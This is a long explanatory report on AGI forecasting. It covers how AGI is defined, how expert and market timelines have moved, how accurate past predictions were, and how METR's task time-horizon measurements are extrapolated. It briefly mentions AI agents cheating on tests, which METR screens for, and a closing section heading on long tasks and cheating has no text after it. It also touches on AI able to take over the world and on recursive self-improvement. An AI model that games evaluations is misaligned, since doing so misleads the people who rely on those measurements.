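# Shorter AGI timelines and decisions made under competitive pressure

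## What does an AGI forecast predict?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match or exceed skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. Forecasters have spent years estimating when one of them will succeed, and many of the estimated dates have moved earlier. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI itself, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026).

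The people who decide how such systems get built and released also compete hard with one another. If they expect AGI soon and expect a rival to get there first, they may shorten checks they would otherwise have wanted, and so make avoidable mistakes. How seriously to take that worry depends partly on how good the forecasts are, and nobody can judge a forecast without knowing what event it predicts.

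### Four tests of AGI

Forecasters broadly agree on the idea of AGI but disagree on how to test for it. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, or whether physical work counts. Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent Anthropic model, already met this definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed, arguing that people do useful cognitive things the model could not yet do, such as managing a profitable vending machine.

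The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks this vagueness is convenient for AI companies, because they can keep attracting investment while AGI always seems near but never arrives. It also points to a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. This criticism is a good reason to distrust a chief executive's loose remark that AGI is near, but it applies less to forecasters who write down an exact test.

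*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the system must meet this standard in every such occupation, if AI overtakes lawyers, accountants and programmers in 2030 but does not meet it in some other occupation until 2045, AGI arrives in 2045.

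A footnote in the same post sets a higher bar than the 90th percentile, describing the test as beating "the top human performance". Definitions also differ in their cost ceilings. FutureSearch, which tracks how individual researchers' forecasts change, requires AI to do most purely cognitive labour more cheaply than people do. A system that costs four times as much as a human would fail that requirement but could still pass the panel's test.

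The forecasting website Metaculus takes a different approach and lists specific feats. Its easier question concerns a "weakly general" system. An older copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires a single unified system that can:

- reliably pass a Turing test (convincing judges that it is human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
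- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a language-comprehension test
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

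The Manifold prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces in full the harder question, about the "first general AI system". The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who try to identify the machine. It must also average 90% on a broad set of knowledge questions, solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt, and direct a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

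*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds this definition both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system could do remote office work or help with research long before it could build the car. But nothing on the list requires long projects or new scientific insight, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

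To see how much the choice of test matters, suppose a forecaster has one fixed set of beliefs. She expects AI to pass the exam and video game tests in 2028, to outperform people at more than half of paid work in 2031, to pass the model car test in 2034, and to outperform strong professionals in the last office occupation in 2042.

| Test | What sets the date | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | Exams, a game and a modest Turing test | 2028 |
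| OpenAI | More than half of paid work | 2031 |
| Metaculus, first general | Robotic assembly | 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The slowest non-physical occupation | 2042 |

A newspaper could report her as expecting AGI in two years or in sixteen, and she would not have changed her mind about anything.

Real forecasts vary in the same way. In late October 2026 the community median on Metaculus was September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the first general one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Answers to that survey also shifted a good deal with the form of the question. Some respondents gave the probability of AGI by a stated year, and others gave the year by which AGI would reach a stated probability. Some of the spread between forecasts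 therefore comes from how AGI is defined and how the question is asked, rather than from disagreement about AI.

### Why the median is not enough

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the dates when AGI might arrive. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. People quote the median because it is a single number, but doing so omits the rest of the distribution.

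Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% chance of AGI by 2032, but the first gives a 20% chance by 2028 and the second only 5%. A company can have a certain safeguard ready by 2028 only if it starts now, which costs $10 million more than starting later. If AGI arrives by 2028 and the safeguard is missing, the company loses $100 million. The expected loss from waiting is $20 million under the first forecast, so the company should start now. It is $5 million under the second, so the company should wait. The two forecasts lead to opposite decisions despite having the same median. Starting early is worthwhile whenever the chance of early arrival exceeds the extra cost of starting now divided by the loss from being unprepared, which is 10% here. The median hardly matters when the possible loss is very large, because a 2% or 3% chance of early arrival can then be enough to justify starting now.

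Actual timelines tend to be lopsided. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 10% chance of fully automated coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The last two dates are more than fifty years apart, compared with five years for the first two. Someone with this distribution thinks the next few years might well be decisive, but also that fully automated coding might take most of the century.

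Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, told Wiblin (2026) that his median forecast for transformative AI was 2038, but that he could not rule out its arrival in nine months. By transformative AI he means systems able to take over the world if they wanted to, in a period when science moves at least twice as fast as before. Ord thinks it is a mistake to treat any one date as certain. He argues that governments should hedge against early arrival, when they would be least prepared, and also continue work that needs a decade. His example is a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if AGI were two years away but might be the most important project of all if it were ten.

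### Forecasts with conditions attached

Many published dates hold only if something else happens. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. But those figures assume that, at some time before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying through gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which moves the unconditional median to somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The product is approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate sets of answers.)

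A more important condition for decisions is that nobody deliberately slows development down, though forecasters do not always state it. The AI Futures Project lists limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy as examples of what might bend its trend downward, but not a decision by governments or companies to go slower. Dates from a model like this are best read as dates for AI development that runs as fast as its inputs allow.

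Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 if nobody slows down and 20% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Her overall chance is 0.7 × 50% plus 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. An investor wants that overall figure, but a president deciding whether to impose the slowdown needs both the 50% and the 20%, because the difference between them is how much the slowdown would lower the chance of AGI by 2032. It would be a mistake for the president to hear "50% by 2032", conclude that AGI is coming regardless, and reject a slowdown for that reason.

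### The usual order of milestones

Forecasters who model the path to AGI usually divide it into stages. The first is automated coding, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition depends on the company's preference, so it can be met without any layoffs. The project's December 2025 wording, an AI that replaces the entire coding staff, sounds stricter, since a company might choose the AI over its engineers and still be much worse off without them.

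Automated research comes next. Besides writing code, improving an AI system requires choosing directions, picking the experiments worth running and interpreting the results, a skill the AI Futures Project calls research taste. The project defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as an AI that has the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers in the field obsolete. After that comes AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is roughly what most people mean by AGI. Superintelligence comes later still, and the project defines it as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

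Any AI that beats experts at virtually everything can also do AI research, but AI could take over AI research while still poor at other work, such as courtroom advocacy. Automated research can therefore come first, and many forecasters treat it as the turning point. Until then, the number of able people limits how much research gets done. Afterwards, a company can run as many copies of its AI researcher as its chips allow. Those copies help build a better researcher, which the company then copies, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress "within the next few years".

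It is uncertain how strong the loop would be. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, going from automated research to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes progress stalls until more computing power is available. The outcome depends largely on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. Lifland gave a 60% chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence in under three years. According to Wiblin's summary, Ord finds an explosion in capability credible but thinks the loop probably will not cause one.

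The Metaculus community's median for the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence is 28 months. Adding that to its September 2027 date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the community's median date for the first general AI system. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and far fewer people answered the question about the gap. Still, the order suggests that a government waiting for AI to pass a demanding test of AGI, such as one that includes assembling a model Ferrari, could find that superintelligence had already arrived.

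### Who decides, and what counts as a mistake

Forecasters on Metaculus give an 87% chance that the group that first develops AGI will belong to a for-profit company. On a separate question, they give an 11% chance that it will be part of a government project. On that view, the heads of a few companies make most of the immediate decisions. They choose whether to train the next model, when to release it, how much computing power goes to safety work, and whether to stop when something looks wrong. Their boards can overrule or replace them. Research leads have less formal power but often more influence over detail, because they pick the experiments and judge whether a strange test result justifies a delay.

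Investors decide which companies to fund and what they expect in return. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market when METR published its findings. A listing would make Anthropic's managers answerable to public shareholders as well. Heads of government can impose binding rules, restrict chip sales or negotiate with rival states. They can also choose not to intervene, and ETV Bharat describes the Trump administration as encouraging AI companies to police themselves on safety. Where a law gives them powers, regulators decide what evidence a company must show and what happens if it does not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes.

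Some of these decisions depend directly on a forecast. OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The typical trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To apply that clause, somebody has to choose a test of AGI and estimate the median date by which a rival will pass it. The people best placed to do so work for the company that would have to stop competing.

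An avoidable mistake is a decision that was poor by the decision maker's own aims, given what they could have known and done at the time, regardless of how it turned out. If the company with the $10 million safeguard waited when the evidence pointed to a 20% chance of AGI by 2028, it made a mistake, even if AGI then took until 2045 and the delay did no harm. Waiting was a reasonable gamble if the evidence pointed to a 5% chance, even if AGI arrived in 2027 and the company lost its $100 million. What decision makers could have known includes facts that nobody bothered to look up, such as what a one-week test would have found if the chief executive had not cancelled it.

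The same rule applies to excessive caution. OpenAI once hesitated to release the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of GPT-2, an early language model, because it was unsure of the effects. Altman now calls that worry misplaced. He may be right, but the absence of harm does not show that hesitating was a mistake. That depends on what OpenAI could have found out beforehand and what was lost by waiting.

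A company that knowingly accepts a danger to the public because the profit is worth it to the company may be acting badly, but it is not making a mistake "by the decision maker's own aims". Better forecasts would not change its choice, though liability or regulation might. Competition makes the remaining phrase, what they could have "done at the time", the hardest to apply. A chief executive may believe that waiting would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. If so, going ahead may be the best choice open to one company acting alone, even when every company in the race would prefer that all of them waited.

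## How have the forecasts changed, and how accurate were they?

It is fair to blame a company for ignoring the chance of early AGI only if the forecasts available to it deserved some trust. Most of the well-known forecasts have moved earlier over the past decade, several by about twenty years, though some moved later for a while before moving earlier again. AGI has not arrived by most definitions, so nobody can check those dates directly. But many of the same people also predicted test scores, revenue and the use of AI at work a year or two ahead, and enough of those predictions can now be checked to show which way people tend to err.

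### How the dates moved

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest round of a survey that the research group has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI conferences. The group asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not anyone adopts them. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 round and by 2042 in the latest one. The biggest jump came between 2022 and 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. Respondents answered the latest round in December 2024, but the results appeared only in September 2026, so the 2042 forecast leaves out almost two years of progress.

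When respondents were asked about every occupation rather than every task, their answer was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation, and the two answers are hard to reconcile. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but it suggests that many respondents have no firm date in mind. The direction of change is more informative than either date, and the occupations answer also moved earlier in the last two rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that it started at 2164 in 2022.

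Ajeya Cotra used a different method in her 2020 Biological Anchors report. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain. She then estimated how fast the computation available for training was growing, counting better algorithms as extra computation. She forecast that the available computation would reach the required amount in the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her forecast to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says her assumptions were mostly correct but her headline date was about twenty years too late. That verdict relies on current forecasts, which could also be wrong.

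Forecast dates also moved later for a time. In early 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at a wide range of cognitive work in 2027. The Observer reports that in February 2026 the group judged that real progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, and moved its estimate for the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. 80,000 Hours attributes part of the pessimism to reasoning models, which companies had trained mainly on problems with checkable answers. These models got much better at maths and code but still could not book a flight or organise an event. Median forecasts on Metaculus also moved later between 2025 and mid-2026.

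By then many other people had already changed their minds about AGI timelines again. Programmers using Claude Opus 4.5 over the winter found they could leave it to work on substantial projects alone. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says the year's evidence shortened his timeline by about a year, and he now finds fully automated AI research plausible by 2028. By August 2026, the AI 2027 team had also moved its dates earlier, and it updated them again in November.

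Company leaders have given some of the earliest dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes two of these leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

| Who | Event | Forecast, with the date they made it |
|---|---|---|
| Conference researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 (2016), 2059 (2022), 2047 (2023), 2042 (December 2024) |
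| Conference researchers | Machines can do every occupation | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023), 2098 (December 2024) |
| Forecasting panel's experts | AI beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, given that most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 2050 (April–May 2026) |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI: exams, a game, a modest Turing test | September 2027 (late October 2026) |
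| Metaculus | First general AI, including robotic assembly | November 2030 (late October 2026) |
| AI 2027 authors | AGI | 2027 (early 2025), 2029–2032 (February 2026), earlier again by August 2026 |
| Amodei | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 (January 2025) |
| Musk | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 (late 2024) |

The change in the forecast behind AI 2027 looks larger than it was. The scenario followed the most likely course of events, and in a distribution with a long tail of later years, the most likely year comes before the median. For example, a forecaster might give 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 5% to 2030, with the rest spread over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027 and her median is 2030, so she could publish 2027 one year and 2030 the next without having changed her view.

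### Todd's scoring of 18 months of predictions

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) compared the central forecast for each question with what happened and noted the direction of the miss. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Many of the forecasts he checked came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. He also checked the December 2024 survey of researchers, AI 2027 and public statements by company leaders.

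| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, higher than most | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026, well above average | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in skilled-human time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
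| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Conference researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026, not yet formally validated |

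Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The outcome fell within Todd's stated range for three of his formal forecasts, and for the other two, progress was much faster than he predicted.

He gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. He often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster rate continued. Second, he had misread how scores grow. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every four months reaches 16% after a year. Someone who sees the first rise, from 2% to 4%, as a gain of two points every four months expects 8%.

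On company leaders, Todd suggests a rule of thumb: whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18. Amodei provides a test. In March 2025 he said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an anonymous blog post, marks this as a failure because it had not happened by September 2025. In mid-2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of its own code at 80%, and by November, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), at more than 90% of merged code. So the 90% mark came roughly 16 to 20 months after Amodei spoke, at a company that probably uses AI for coding more than most do. That is about the limit of Todd's rule. (The counting itself is loose. The head of Claude Code said in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated.)

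An event predicted within six months that takes 18 is a year late, but it also takes three times as long as predicted. If the same ratio held for a claim that AGI is two years away, AGI would take up to six years. If leaders instead tend to be about a year late however far ahead they predict, it would take about three. Todd's evidence covers short-range predictions, so it can't show which pattern applies to longer ones.

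### Was everyone really too slow?

Most of the misses in Todd's account share a cause. Someone who wrongly expected the faster trend to fade would have made forecasts that were too low for maths, programming and task length, so the three misses are little more evidence of poor forecasting than one would be. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reaches a more favourable conclusion about a different set of forecasts. The median respondent expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7%. The median forecast was also fairly close on software engineering and computer use, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark.

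The FrontierMath forecast succeeded partly because of timing, though. OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored 24%, while people were still submitting answers. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that o3 had already beaten the median end-of-2025 forecast of those who answered before the announcement. Eight months later, most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expected a score below 32% by the end of 2026, which is lower than the Epoch respondents had expected by the end of 2025. The panel had more information by then, so the difference probably comes from who was answering.

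Older records suggest that people underestimate progress on benchmarks in particular. A study for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament did this, but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 specific milestones in the 2016 survey of researchers and judged their overall forecast of the pace "just right". The same researchers' longer-range forecast has been less stable. They gave 2061 for high-level machine intelligence, a date that later respondents have moved by 19 years.

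Scores on tasks closer to ordinary work have risen somewhat more slowly than scores on hard benchmarks. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgments from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks from their occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the spring of 2024 and a little over 70% in the summer of 2025. Gains are harder to make near the top of a scale, so odds give a fairer comparison than percentage points. The odds of success on these tasks rose by a factor of about 1.6 over 15 months, while the odds on FrontierMath rose by a factor of about 2.2 in the 12 months after o3 scored 24% at the end of 2024.

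The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a similar complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than in AI 2027's forecast or in projections from METR's tests. Staff may give models harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate, but that possibility is not a good reason to ignore the gap.

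The accuracy of AI 2027 therefore depends on the measure. In a later update that Todd cites, AI 2027 put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, up from about two-thirds in February. If the scenario takes two and a half years to reach AGI, it would take three years and nine months at two-thirds speed and just over three years at 80% speed. The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. If Naam is right, it also predicted much faster progress on real research tasks than has occurred.

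Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect so far on GDP or employment, and most forecasters expected none by now. Richard Hanania makes the same distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, arguing that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right but that the predicted transformation of the world has not happened yet. Revenue falls between benchmark scores and these broader effects. It shows that customers find AI worth paying for, which benchmarks can't show, but customers may pay for help with a job long before AI can do all of it.

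In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wrongly predicted that radiologists would disappear as a profession within five years. In an interview quoted by Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he says AI did learn to read scans, but hospitals did more scans because reading them became cheaper. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans and "never talked to people".

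### Reasons for distrust

The people who predict the earliest dates for AGI also have products to sell. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regard company leaders' claims as marketing that helps justify enormous investment. That is a good reason to discount what Amodei or Musk says about AGI, and Musk's date of 2025 has already passed. But commercial motives can't explain why academics' dates also moved earlier, or why superforecasters, who have no such products, made the largest errors in the opposite direction.

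Copying among forecasters is harder to rule out. Naam notes that several prominent projections rest on the same METR data, so if those data are misleading, the projections will all be wrong. Wiblin thinks opinion about AI has swung up and down since 2021 "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". The winter of 2025–26 fits that description. Epoch AI's index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, kept rising at the faster rate it had followed since September 2024, while people first lengthened their timelines and then shortened them. They did have some new evidence, because the latest agents worked better on their own, and for longer, than any earlier ones. Still, forecasters who read the same charts and one another's posts are far from independent, so their agreement on a date near 2030 is weak evidence by itself.

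The results also depend on who responds. Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, although in the 2023 round most groups had responded at similar rates. Frontier companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names, so their staff are probably under-represented. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. A survey with more company staff would probably have produced an earlier date. It is unclear whether that date would have been more accurate, because those staff see unreleased models but also chose to work at, and often own shares in, companies that bet on AGI.

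Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 survey in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI paper authors when AI would match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% answered that it already had, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. The median answer therefore falls around 2030, twenty years before the forecasting panel's, but the survey had a tiny sample and used a definition of AGI that is easier to meet. Just over half of the respondents also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect that breakthrough soon.

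Survey respondents have put AGI fewer years away over time, although critics often say it always seems to be the same distance away. They put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The earlier *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025; first published in a shorter version in 2014) gives a median between 2040 and 2050. Its definition was somewhat easier to meet, but the forecast a decade later still fell in that range, which was by then ten years closer.

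The complaint is stronger against individuals. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026), a blog post, accuses Amodei of predicting in March 2025, October 2025 and January 2026 that software engineering would be automated within six months. He keeps giving short deadlines, but the claims differ. In March he was talking about AI writing 90% of code. In January, according to the Observer, he said AI might be six to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish, which includes deciding what to build and checking that it works.

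### Errors in reading the record

Several of the 14 mistakes about AGI timelines that Ord listed for Wiblin apply here. One is using the same words for different events, as with Metaculus' forecast of 2027 and the panel's forecast of 2050. Another is treating a forecast of what AI could do as a forecast of what will happen, which was part of Hinton's error about radiologists.

The mistake that matters most for Todd's findings is assuming that the current benchmark is the last obstacle to AGI. AI's score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in under two years, and anyone who had assumed this about FrontierMath would have expected AGI by now. Forecasters have repeatedly been surprised by how quickly AI passes a given test, but nobody knows how many abilities AI will still lack after passing it. A forecaster who chose a late date because she assumed slow progress on tests like these should move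 it earlier, but the results give little reason to change a date based on the belief that AI lacks some ability no current test measures.

The panel probably corrected for some of its past errors, but not all of them, when it gave 2050 as its date for AGI. Its members had expected much slower progress in maths and programming than occurred, which is a reason to suspect that the date is too late. But they gave it in the spring of 2026, after much of this unexpected progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that they had already raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. Subtracting several years from 2050 because of Todd's scores would partly repeat a correction they had already made.

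Ord's 80% range for when transformative AI will arrive runs from about three years away to more than a hundred, and he thinks the best short answer is "We don't know". He worries that a minister might hear this as permission to assume whichever date is convenient. He thinks some of his colleagues are too confident that AGI is close, but that governments make the bigger mistake by paying too little attention to the chance that it is.

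## Do measured capabilities point to AGI within a few years?

Many forecasts that put AGI around 2030 rely on one chart, in which METR plots the length of software tasks that each leading AI model can complete against the model's release date. That length has grown exponentially since 2019. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project calls METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". If the growth continues, AI will be able to complete month-long software tasks sometime between January 2027 and January 2028. Predicting a date for AGI from this trend requires further assumptions, some of which have little evidence to support them.

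### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set behind the figures below has 228, from looking up a fact to projects that take more than a day, and a program can score each one.
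2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average do the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which stops one very slow person from dominating. Where it lacks reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.
3. METR runs the AI model six times on each task and reviews the runs for cheating.
4. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

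Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as follows, where p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side of the equation is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

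Suppose that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. A model with a 16-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1 (80%) on a four-hour task, 2 to 1 (67%) on an eight-hour task, 1 to 1 (50%) on a 16-hour task and 1 to 2 (33%) on a 32-hour task. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave METR to test in early 2026, roughly fits this pattern, since Naam puts its 80% horizon at four hours.

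A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only ones where running it again would help.

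### How fast the horizon has grown

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
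| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | |

METR (2026) published the first five rows in January, and in March it corrected a fitting mistake that affected its measurements. The range for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), in which METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

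The growth rate depends on where the trend starts. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

The seven-month trend has already been a poor predictor. A METR employee calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March.

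METR's newest results appeared on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

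### From two working days to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times the 16-hour horizon, so the horizon has to double 3.4 times to reach it. That takes 301 days at 89 days per doubling and 663 days at 196. The table counts from mid-March 2026. Its last column starts from the four-hour horizon at 80% success, which needs 5.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) at 50% | Working year (2,000 hours) at 50% | Working month at 80% |
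|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 | July 2027 |
| 4 months | Late April 2027 | July 2028 | December 2027 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 | February 2029 |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, predicted that AI would be able to do month-long software tasks by about 2030. On these figures, that would happen two or three years sooner.

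The calculation assumes that 16 hours was the right starting point. If the true figure was 32 hours, every date at 50% success comes one doubling time earlier, and if it was eight, one doubling time later. The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, which requires money, chips and new ideas to keep coming fast enough. Finally, it assumes that difficulty rises with length for tasks longer than any METR has tried in the same way as it did for shorter ones.

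*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) runs a similar projection 10,000 times with different samples of models to get a range of dates. The range covers uncertainty about which models to include, but not uncertainty about METR's tasks, which is probably at least as large. The paper presents its dates as an extrapolation, not as a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

From March, the 89-day trend would reach about 110 hours by late November 2026, the four-month trend about 65 and the 196-day trend about 40. Benjamin Todd's rough estimate for late 2026 is that the best available models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours, according to Naam. Todd converted scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). His estimate seems to favour the slowest trend if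 the count starts in March, but if it starts with Opus 4.5, about a year before the estimate, 35 hours is 2.7 doublings in 12 months, or one every four and a half months. The difference may arise because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in March, or because the measurement was off. About four months is the most defensible doubling time, and a noisy result for a single model is a poor reason to move far from it in either direction.

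### Long tasks and cheating

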